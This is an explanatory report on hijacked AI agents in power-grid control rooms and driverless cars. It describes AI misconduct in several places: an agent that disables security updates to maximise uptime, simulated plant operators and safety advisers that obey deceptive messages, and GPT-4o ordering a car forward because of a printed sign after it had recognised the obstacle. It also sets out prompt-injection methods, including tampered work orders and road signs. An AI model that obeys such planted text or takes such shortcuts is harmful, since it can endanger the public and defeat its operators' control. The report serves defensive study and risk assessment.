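# Compromised AI agents in power grids and autonomous vehicles: consequences, requirements and limits on authority

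## What are these agents, and what does it mean for one to be compromised?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The tools may be a search engine, a company database or, in an electricity control room, the program that opens and closes switches. An agent is compromised, or hijacked, when its actions serve an outsider because somebody has tampered with what it reads, its credentials, its software or its model. The harm depends mostly on which systems the agent can access, so it helps to know first how a power grid and a driverless car normally work.

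Both rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a loop as a sensor that takes a measurement, a controller that compares it with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator, such as a motor or a circuit breaker, that applies the correction.

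### How a grid runs

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grids, likens an interconnected grid to a single large machine in which all the generators turn in step. Its speed is the frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America, which rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when generation falls short. Small mismatches occur constantly and partly correct themselves, because when the frequency drops, motors draw slightly less power and governors on the generators slightly increase their output. Organisations called balancing authorities correct the remaining mismatch by adjusting power plants in their own areas. In most of North America, they base these adjustments on how far the frequency is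 from its nominal value and how far the flows across their borders are from schedule.

A balanced grid can still overload its lines, because each line has limited capacity and operators cannot simply choose the path power takes. When one line opens, its flow shifts immediately to the remaining lines.

Operators watch all this through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects readings from remote equipment and sends commands back. A control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, every five or sixty seconds in NIST's examples. The energy management system (EMS) is a set of programs that runs on top of SCADA. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) defines the EMS's main parts. The state estimator combines the incoming measurements with a model of the network and calculates the voltage at every node. The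 result, called the state estimate, is the operator's best picture of voltages and flows. Contingency analysis uses this estimate to predict what would happen if a particular line or generator failed, so an error in the estimate carries over into the predictions.

Protective relays, the devices that trip a breaker when they detect a fault, usually have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control room. Partly for that reason, a control room can lose some of its monitoring without customers losing power. NERC counted 220 reports of lost energy management system (EMS) functions from 2018 to 2020. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. That record is reassuring about the loss of EMS functions, but it doesn't show what would happen if the system issued wrong commands.

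The computer networks behind these systems are usually described with the Purdue model, which divides them into layers from level 0 (field devices) to level 5 (business systems). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI by level.

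| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Local supervision, including SCADA and operators' screens | Models that catch early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and archives of operating data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
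| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that streamline workflows, joint analysis of business and OT data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the control network. The layers are meant to be kept separate, so traffic should cross between them only at a few guarded places. An agent that can both read business documents and command a breaker has access to layers on both sides of that separation.

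### How a driverless car runs

A driverless car runs the same kind of loop, but faster. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive it without a human within set conditions. The system takes readings from cameras, radar and often laser scanners, and software uses them to map the road and the things moving on it. A planner then picks a path, and the steering, brakes and motor follow it. The loop repeats many times a second. It runs on board because a car cannot wait for a distant server before it brakes. Some newer designs include a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text and so can read the words on a sign.

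The company's back-end servers handle the slower work of assigning trips, distributing maps and software updates, and collecting logs. When the driving system cannot continue safely, it should bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition.

People still assist autonomous vehicles remotely. After US Senator Markey put questions to seven companies, his office (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) described this assistance as approvals or clarifications for a car in a confusing situation, while the driving system stays responsible for the driving. It also reported that the exact role varies by manufacturer. The robotaxi company Waymo has too few remote staff to watch every car. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. The company says in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers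 in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that these staff do not steer or drive, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

In a power grid control room, an agent usually supplements a control system that already worked without it, so operators can switch it off and carry on. In a driverless car, the AI is the control system, so switching it off leaves the car without a driver.

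### Reading, recommending, executing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Official descriptions agree on the parts, however. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a language model surrounded by tools, outside data sources, memory and planning routines. Somebody gives the agent a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and it works out the steps. CISA defines an agent more broadly, as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates autonomous actions using AI models. That definition also covers a car's driving system, even if the system processes no text.

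Agents differ much more in what they may do with their conclusions than in how they are built. Some may only read data and summarise it or answer questions. Some may recommend, drafting an action that a person carries out or rejects. Others may execute, sending commands to the equipment with nobody in between. CISA draws a similar line between passive AI, whose recommendations can go through a company's usual process for approving changes, and active AI that directly influences control, where trouble can escalate before operators notice. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants developers to keep "Reader" and "Actuator" as separate roles with clear boundaries.

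*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares five published language-model systems for power grids and classes four of them as able to execute actions. The fifth draws charts and answers questions. These are research systems, so the comparison is little evidence of what utilities run.

Another example from Rafy helps show what the degrees of authority change. Someone tampers with a work order to instruct a grid agent to open a heavily loaded line, supposedly to clear a diagnostic code. The following numbers are invented. A town draws 100 megawatts over two lines, one carrying 60 and the other 40, each with a limit of 70. A third line is out for repair.

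If the agent can only read, the strange request appears in a summary but has no effect on the grid. If it can recommend, an operator sees a switching request with a plausible reason and can compare it with the contingency analysis, which already shows that the town needs that line. If the agent can execute, the command goes through because it names a real line and has the correct format. All 100 megawatts shift to the remaining line, 43 per cent above its limit. Unless operators cut demand quickly, that line's protective relay will disconnect it to save the equipment, and the town will lose power even though the breaker and the relay have both worked as designed.

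These degrees are less distinct than they look. An operator who has approved forty sensible suggestions may not check the next one carefully, and Rafy counts this automation bias as part of the safety problem. An agent that can only read can still do harm by leaking what it reads.

### Four ways to compromise an agent

The tampered work order is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that developers generally have to combine their own trusted instructions with outside data, such as an email, a file or a web page, in a single input. Nothing in that input reliably marks where the instructions end and the data begins. In a control centre, the outside text could be a vendor's document, a ticket or a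 note on an alarm. For a car whose model reads text, it could be a sign. CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" only for this route, but an outsider can gain control of an agent's actions in other ways.

False measurements can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose that the work order is honest and asks for any lightly loaded line to come out of service, but corrupted readings show the 60-megawatt line as nearly idle. Even an agent with flawless judgement would open that line, and a filter that looks for suspicious text would find none. Control engineers knew this problem long before language models. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators, whether to hide unauthorised changes or to prompt the wrong action, among the incidents an OT system may face. The equivalent for a car is an image altered so that its software mistakes one object for another, such as a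 doctored road sign. A sign that carries a written order to the model would be an injection instead.

An attack that uses stolen credentials may not involve the model at all. Agents prove their identity to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Anyone with a copy can pose as the agent and send the command to open the line. The records then attribute the command to a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

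The last way to compromise an agent is through its suppliers. An agent depends on a model, the data that trained it, tools from other companies and updates to all of these. An attacker who corrupts any of them has tampered with the agent before it reads its first ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's overly broad permissions, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. In the grid example, a corrupted tool for reading tickets could rewrite an honest work order before the agent sees it. That would be both a supplier compromise and a planted instruction, so the categories overlap. This report still separates them because they need different defences. Better document screening, for example, would not stop an attacker from using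 a stolen key.

### Why an honest mistake can look the same

All of this can happen without an attacker. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, and predictive models lose accuracy as conditions drift away from their training data. Agents can also pursue a goal through harmful shortcuts. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause restarts. Rafy uses the term "action blindness" for the grid version, in which an agent issues a correctly formed command but misses its physical consequences. A badly worded but honest work order could therefore lead an agent to open the same line and black out the same town. The breaker responds to a valid command, and nothing in the command shows whether deceit or confusion produced it. CISA advises that LLMs "almost certainly should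 not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they are unreliable and invent answers.

After an incident, investigators need to know whether the agent made a mistake or was compromised. A mistake calls for correcting the agent or its instructions, while a compromise means finding how the attacker got in, replacing keys and treating everything else the agent touched as suspect. Mistakes are not timed to cause harm, but an attacker can wait until a power line is out for repair, try again after a failure, and falsify the readings that would reveal the attack. A low error rate in normal operation is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave under attack.

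Engineers distinguish safety from security. Functional safety, in CISA's usage, concerns physical harm to people and property, and includes protections such as a relay that disconnects an overheating line. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, and includes protecting an agent's keys. Leaking network diagrams is a security failure with no immediate safety consequence. If an agent opens the wrong line by mistake, that can be a safety failure without a security breach, whereas the tampered work order involves both kinds of failure. NIST lists interference with safety systems among the possible incidents, which is a reason to keep those systems out of reach of whatever controls the process. Engineers traditionally built safety systems with no connection to the rest of the control system, though some modern designs allow the two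 to communicate.

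## Where are such agents in use, and has one been turned against its operator?

As of late 2026, the agents that grid operators and their suppliers describe in public read data and recommend actions, and a person decides what to do. Software in driverless cars has much more authority, since it steers and brakes without a person approving each action. Attackers repeatedly hit US energy and water systems in 2026, sometimes with AI-written scripts, but the published accounts of those attacks do not describe anyone hijacking an operator's own agent.

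### Power grids

Until recently, AI played a small part in running grids. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the programme entry for an industry conference session, gives customer chatbots and isolated forecasts as the typical products. The session was about an exception at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's transmission grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. When the owner of a generator or line asks to take it out of service, CAISO uses agents to review whether the grid can spare the equipment that day. In the earlier example of the town with two working lines, a review like this would have come before the third line went out for repair.

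The fullest description is Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the software company that built the system with CAISO, so this is a supplier's account. CAISO receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. One agent reviews the next day's outages overnight, compares them with past ones and writes a report that flags anomalies, covering more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change.

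OATI also lists "autonomous agents" that combine these jobs. Here "autonomous" means that an event can start them without anyone asking. The system runs in production, but it only makes recommendations and does not switch equipment. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority.

A hijacked agent in this position could pass an outage that the grid cannot withstand, but a human reviewer would still have to approve it. Reviewers often have time to catch such an error, because planning for some outages begins three or four months ahead. The safeguard depends on how closely they look. Khuhro's figures imply about three and a half minutes of analyst time per request, and a reviewer with hundreds of requests may well spend most of that time on the ones the agent has flagged. A request that the agent wrongly treated as normal could then get less attention than it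 did before the agent was introduced. Khuhro gives no figure for how often the agents miss a problem. When the audience at a 2026 engineering conference asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI's output with that of older methods and keeping people involved.

Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a case description from the European electricity industry's association, covers an agent that takes more initiative. Control room operators normally start and configure many separate analysis programs by hand. Enline's agent watches the incoming measurements for anomalies, and its language model then chooses which studies to run and in what order. It sends the operator a recommendation with a record of how it got there. The description outlines a rollout of about a year, which starts with technical preparation. The agent then runs alongside the operators without affecting their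 work, a stage called shadow operation, before assisting them in a pilot.

Eurelectric reports that operators accepted 70 to 85 per cent of the recommendations, ran five to eight times as many studies per shift and cut their decision time by 40 to 65 per cent. It names no utility and no source for these figures, so they are weak evidence that anyone uses the product in live operation. If the figures are roughly right, they are also a little worrying, because operators would have several times more analysis to judge and about half as long for each decision. The acceptance rate does not measure whether they rejected the right recommendations.

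The national laboratories' systems are further from daily use. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a group of agents that an operator can question in ordinary language. One schedules power production, and another simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that might fail. Language models coordinate the work, but established engineering tools produce all the numbers, and the system verifies them before the operator sees them. This design is a good defence against invented figures but offers less protection against false measurements, because a reliable solver will still give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Argonne's researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models, not on a working grid.

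The eGridGPT project at the National Laboratory of the Rockies includes a tool that helps operators interpret SCADA alarms. It runs on the premises and needs no outside cloud service. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) explains why utilities hesitate to go further: the grid follows physical laws, not probabilities; confidentiality agreements keep operating data from AI developers; and extreme events may not resemble anything in the training data. Choi's slides show the tool's dashboard but no utility that relies on it.

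PowerAgent, from Harvard, is also a demonstration. Xie (2025) presented it to a committee of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, in a December 2025 talk titled *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems*. The talk does not show that ERCOT uses the system. In one example, the agents work out how a new data centre would affect line congestion and voltages, then suggest remedies. This is a planning study, which engineers complete long before anything connects to the grid. Xie told the committee that such agents tend to make mistakes on complex tasks and are susceptible to adversarial attacks.

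| System | Most it may do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO and OATI's outage agents | Recommend | In production |
| Enline's operator assistant | Recommend, after choosing and running its own studies | Commercial product, no utility named |
| GridMind | Recommend | Research, tested on standard grid models |
| eGridGPT's alarm tool | Advise on alarms | Demonstration |
| PowerAgent | Recommend | Demonstration |

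None of the five systems sends commands to grid equipment. However, this is a small group that developers chose to publicise, so some utility may have gone further. Some of the industry's plans go further. Khuhro describes a vision from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, in which AI supports the actions themselves, including switching and dispatching generators, with a person involved and manual control preserved. The panel also expected more pilots to enter production within a year.

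Another speaker on the panel, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, proposed a safeguard that suits this next step. The agents would run a contingency analysis on an action before recommending it. The laboratory warned that stale data leads to invalid answers and possibly to cascading failures, so the analysis would have to use current data.

### Driverless fleets

Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the current number at 4,000 to 4,500 and counts 15 metropolitan areas with a service. The plans may slip. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To reach it, Waymo would have to double its fleet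 in ten weeks, after growing it by only about a third since February.

According to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so nobody aboard can notice that something is wrong or call for help.

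In May 2026, Tesla's ride service gave its software less independence than Waymo's did (Electrek, 2026). Most Tesla rides had a safety driver who could take over from the software. Waymo offered fully driverless rides across more than 1,400 square miles, far more than Tesla's service area in three cities. Tesla may have removed many of its safety drivers since then.

Every driverless car executes actions rather than only recommending them, because nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel. By contrast, a person can review a grid agent's recommended outage the day before it happens. The fleet figures do not show how many of these cars use a vision-language model, the kind of software that might follow an instruction written on a sign.

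Waymo says its ordinary remote assistants have less authority than the car itself and can only advise its driving system. If so, someone who took over an assistant's account could give a car bad advice but could not steer it. Other manufacturers may set looser limits, and Waymo will have more reason to loosen its own as its fleet grows. At February's ratio of one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 people on duty at a time, up from 70. To avoid that expense, a company would have to give each worker more cars or leave more decisions to software.

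### Has anyone hijacked one?

The 2026 accounts of attacks on power and water systems contain no case of a hijacked AI agent harming a grid. The reports on Waymo and Tesla don't mention a hijacked fleet either, but they are mostly about expansion and might not cover one. The lack of reported cases does not show that agents resist hijacking.

Attackers have had little opportunity to turn a power-grid agent against its operator. An agent that can only recommend actions cannot open a breaker, so an attacker who wants to cause a blackout has more direct ways to do it. The absence of cases partly reflects how little authority these agents have, and it is weak evidence of how they would behave with more. Driverless cars, by contrast, have been executing decisions on public roads every day, in the thousands. A clean record there would be stronger evidence, but only if someone had investigated the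 fleets' failures for signs of hijacking.

A hijacking could also go unrecognised because it can look like an honest mistake in the records. Operators do not always publish what they find. In August, the press reported that hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. Nothing in that report suggests that an AI agent was involved, but the case shows how little outsiders may learn about an attack on a power company.

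### Attackers who use AI as their own tool

In the best-documented use of AI against infrastructure in 2026, attackers used it to write their software. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint US advisory published on 19 August, reports that attackers probed US programmable logic controllers (PLCs) with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. PLCs are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery on site. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The NSA (2026) announcement lists energy generation and distribution among the targeted sectors, along with water treatment.

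That campaign was one of several. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) is a separate warning, issued in April and updated in July. Also in July, an attack hit 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*. The agencies have not said who is behind the activity described in the August advisory.

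The damage so far has been limited. Sabin reports that attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, and that the shutdown of the British plant did not affect the country's wider power supply. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but had not fundamentally changed how they break in. The August advisory says the same, and its main recommendations are familiar: taking controllers off the internet, installing security updates, restricting access and watching for unusual activity.

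The campaign makes a breach of a grid agent's surroundings more likely, and the breach would come through controllers rather than the documents that discussions of hijacking tend to concentrate on. Controllers sit at level 1, near the bottom of the Purdue model, and some of the measurements an agent depends on pass through them. A compromised controller could send false readings to an agent whose own software, keys and instructions were intact. The risk varies a lot between operators, because the campaign depends on controllers that are exposed or badly protected. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA do not say how many controllers the attackers compromised, so their advisory can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

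The advisory suggests that operators look for configuration changes with no matching work order. This is a sensible way to find an intruder running a script, but it would miss a hijacked agent acting on a tampered work order, because the change would match the order. To catch that, someone would also have to check that the order itself was genuine.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes an October study by the cybersecurity firm Frenos, which gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three of the models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts, but three that the researchers classed as frontier models managed only 18 to 32 per cent. The gap is hard to explain because Frenos did not name any of the models.

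A plan is far from a break-in, and the company sells security to the kind of operators its results would alarm. Still, the study suggests that the need for specialist planning skill will hold attackers back less than it used to. Operators also have reason to protect site information that an agent can read, since the models in the study started with such information.

The strongest evidence about breaking into a network comes from a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older one. The institute had switched off the models'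 cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's summary of its paper, describes the target as an enterprise network, so the result does not show that a model could reach a circuit breaker or take over a car. It is more relevant to the business layers at levels 4 and 5, where CISA says language models are usually used. An agent there shares a network with the tickets and documents it reads, and perhaps with the keys it uses. The models got into the simulated network even though the institute had not planted a route in and had asked the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to review the design. Operators should therefore decide what an agent can do on the assumption that a capable attacker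 may reach the systems around it. An alert security team might well have stopped some of the runs, but the test did not measure that.

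## How easily are these agents misled in published tests?

In published tests, attacks succeeded from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model, the task and how much the attacker knew. The lowest rates come from recent language models that handle emails and code, and the highest from an older model that read a printed sign while choosing a drone's or car's next action. The tests used simulators, photographs, a small robot and a few production cars, but none targeted a working control room or a robotaxi in service.

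Two studies tested AI in the settings closest to power grids and driverless cars. In one, a team of AI operators ran a simulated nuclear plant while receiving deceptive messages. In the other, models directing vehicles saw misleading signs.

### Five AI operators run a nuclear plant

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) set *NRT-Bench* in a nuclear control room because decades of public documents describe how operators there divide the work and check each other. Five AI agents run the simulated plant. One has final command, two look after the reactor and the turbine, one does minor jobs in the field, and one independently reviews decisions as a safety adviser. In each run, the same language model plays all five roles.

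The plant exists only as text and numbers. A program tracks 14 quantities, such as pressures and temperatures, and uses them to update the status of six critical safety functions, which include controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and maintaining the integrity of the containment building. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and the run stops as soon as one is lost. Lee and colleagues count only the loss of a function as harm. This is a strength of the study, because many similar tests ask another language model to judge from the conversation whether anything harmful happened.

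The attacker can only send messages, which may come from an outsider, someone posing as a colleague, a supplier's documents or an auxiliary agent that the attacker controls. The attacker can send up to ten messages per session and gets a short summary of the team's reaction after each one. The agents' small actions take effect immediately. Larger ones need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor, and fixed rules forbid a few outright, such as disabling a safety system.

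The attacker in NRT-Bench cannot alter the plant's instruments. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on safety checks for grid agents, points out that neither NRT-Bench nor the related work it reviews corrupts the evidence that an agent and its safety check both rely on. The results therefore cover agents that an attacker has persuaded to take a bad action, but not agents that act sensibly on false measurements.

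To compare four models fairly, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 attack sessions they had already recorded, sending each model the same messages in the same order.

| Model running the plant | Sessions that ended in a loss | Share of 149 | Sessions that only this model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

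The best and worst models differ by only five failed sessions, but the models mostly failed in different sessions. In 50 of the 149 sessions, at least one model failed, and in 37 of those exactly one did. The counts in the table imply that two models failed in another 11 sessions and three failed in 2. All four models never failed in the same session.

### Would a mix of models be safer?

Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel of four different models would have lost no sessions if all four had to approve every action. Each of the 50 successful attack sessions failed against at least one of the models, so in principle some member of the panel would always have objected.

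Lee and colleagues call this figure "only an oracle-style upper bound", because nobody ran the panel. The calculation uses each model's result from working alone and assumes that a model that avoided the harmful action in its own session would have vetoed it in another model's session. That may not be true, because a model can avoid the action by making a different choice early on, and might still approve it if another model proposed it. They add that a working panel would be slower and more expensive, would need a way to settle disagreements, and might face an attacker who adapts to it.

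Requiring every model to agree also makes actions easy to block. One scenario starts with a coolant leak, and the operators are supposed to authorise emergency water injection. If a single misled model could delay that, the panel would have created a new risk of losing the plant, which the replay does not measure.

The lack of overlap is also less striking than it looks. Lee and colleagues describe the models' vulnerabilities as "nearly disjoint", but models that each fail about a tenth of the time will rarely all fail in the same session, even if their failures are unrelated. Multiplying the four failure rates gives about one session in 7,000 in which all four would fail, so finding none in 149 is unsurprising. If the failures were unrelated, at least one model would fail in about 55 sessions. The study found 50, so if anything the failures overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

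Unrelated failures would still help a panel, but showing that the variety of models helps would require comparing the mixed panel with four copies of one model. Language models often respond differently to the same input, and Lee and colleagues ran each model with only one random seed. If Claude Haiku lost a different 13 sessions on a second run, four copies of it might do almost as well as the mixed panel. I expect using different models to add something, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

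### The same guardrails, two different results

Lee and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on two of the models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It covered eight combinations: normal operation or a small coolant leak, with or without a set of ten guardrails, and with or without the safety adviser. The guardrails are checks between the attacker and the plant. For example, one verifies where a message came from, and another requires a second agent to approve serious actions.

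Across the eight combinations, GPT-5.4 mini lost 23.7 per cent of sessions and Claude Haiku 37.5 per cent. Both figures are far higher than in the replay, where Claude Haiku did best, but the two sets of results can't be compared because the attacks were different. In the larger experiment, an attacking model wrote new messages for each target and adjusted them to its reactions, while the replay used fixed messages.

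The two tests also differ in how sessions were selected. Before the replay, Lee and colleagues dropped any session with fewer than three messages from the attacker, so the 149 sessions exclude attacks that originally succeeded with the first or second message. Neither test gives the probability that a real control room would fail, but the replay is better for comparing models, and the fresh attacks are closer to what a determined attacker would do.

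With all ten guardrails on, GPT-5.4 mini's losses fell by 6.9 percentage points, from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent, while Claude Haiku's rose by 2.1 points, from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify guardrails separately from the model they surround. The conclusion is sensible, but Claude Haiku's rise is weak evidence for it. With about 287 sessions on each side, chance could shift the difference by about eight points in either direction, so the guardrails may have had no effect on Claude Haiku or even helped a little. The improvement for GPT-5.4 mini is also close to what chance could produce.

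During normal operation with all the guardrails on, adding the safety adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 of 72 sessions to 1 but raised Claude Haiku's from 24 to 31. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude Haiku approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority, while the one running on GPT-5.4 mini vetoed such requests. Lee and colleagues warn that the largest effects come from this one combination of conditions and need to be replicated.

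An adviser that uses the same model as the operators is a poor check on them, because a message that misleads them may also mislead the adviser. A follow-up study could pair operators using one developer's model with an adviser using another's. In this study, all five agents always used the same model.

Checks in ordinary program code do not have this weakness, because a message cannot change their rules, but the evidence for them in NRT-Bench is mixed. Lee and colleagues credit a hard-coded lock with keeping the success rate of one category of attack below 15 per cent against both models in the larger experiment. In the replay, however, attacks in that category succeeded against one of the other models in 7 of 18 sessions. A separate study, *SiLR* (2026), recorded no successful attack in 60 attempts on agents whose actions had to pass an outside check, although with so small a sample the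 true success rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

The agents in the simulated plant could carry out small actions themselves, unlike the grid agents that developers describe in public. A set of rules stood in for the human supervisor. A real supervisor might catch more attacks, or fewer after a long shift of sensible requests. Utilities can best use the study as a warning about handing over more control and as a reason to test the exact combination of model and guardrails they plan to use.

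### Printed signs that redirect a car or a drone

A vehicle's AI can take in hostile instructions through its camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed words in a scene could change what a vision-language model told a vehicle to do. The work, which was on the programme of a 2026 IEEE conference on secure machine learning, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

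The main tests covered three tasks:

- **Landing.** A drone has to make an emergency landing, and the model chooses between an empty rooftop and a crowded one.
- **Driving.** A research system called DriveLM gives the model six photographs from around a car, asks it a series of questions about them and then asks for an action, such as braking for pedestrians.
- **Tracking.** A system called CloudTrack asks the model whether a car that a drone has spotted is the police car it is looking for.

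The researchers added a sign to each image and counted how often the model gave the answer they wanted. They designed the signs on one set of images and tested them on a second set, which better indicates how a sign would work in a place the designer had not photographed. The table shows the results for the second set.

| Task | Images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
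|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | Simulated | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | Real street photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Tracking | Simulated | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The columns without a sign show how often each model made the mistake anyway. InternVL was not very good at the task and gave the attacker's preferred driving answer a third of the time with no sign in view. The sign added only 18 points, and the margin of error on each figure is about 15. GPT-4o rarely made the mistake without a sign, so nearly all of its 82 per cent comes from the sign. A more capable model can thus be easier to misdirect. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over better to new images with GPT-4o because it reads text better.

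GPT-4o's rates were almost the same on the images that the researchers used to design the signs: 73 per cent for landing, 82 for driving and 92 for tracking. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1 per cent for landing and 95.5 for tracking, but neither figure matches the paper's results table.

A moving vehicle is harder to mislead than a model given a single image, because its camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. Burbano and colleagues therefore also flew a simulated drone towards two rooftops, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign was placed there. The signs still worked in simulated rain, with success rates between 62 and 80 per cent on the two drone tasks.

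The only physical test used a small robot car in a university corridor. A second robot stood in its way, so the right order was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward in 4 per cent of cases without a sign, 88 per cent with a printed sign on the other robot and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it. InternVL did so in 17, 54 and 42 per cent of cases. The researchers measured these rates on photographs they took from the car in various positions and lighting conditions, so the rates are for wrong orders, not collisions.

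In one case, GPT-4o explained that a robot was ahead and that moving forward could cause a collision, then ordered the car forward because of the sign. A sharper camera would not have prevented this, because the model had already recognised the obstacle but gave the sign's text more weight than the danger.

Burbano and colleagues conclude that such a system has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. A car that ignored all text, they note, could not follow a road worker's handheld sign. Accepting instructions only from authenticated sources could work in a home, where the system knows who lives there, but a car on a public street has to respond to strangers. They list filters and additional training as possible defences but did not test any.

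### From test models to cars on the road

The CHAI tests favoured the attacker in several ways. The researchers could try signs on the target model beforehand, and they knew its standing instructions. An outsider would know much less about a commercial car. The models were also general-purpose, with no special training for driving. Burbano and colleagues doubt that such training alone would remove the weakness, but they left the question for later work.

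The bigger difference is that the robot car's model worked from a camera and its answer was the driving command. A robotaxi's radar or laser scanners can still measure the distance to an obstacle when a sign misleads the model, and a vision-language model might only advise the car's planner. Manufacturers do not generally publish how much weight that advice carries, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the 82 per cent would apply to a robotaxi. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* reported that CHAI was not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

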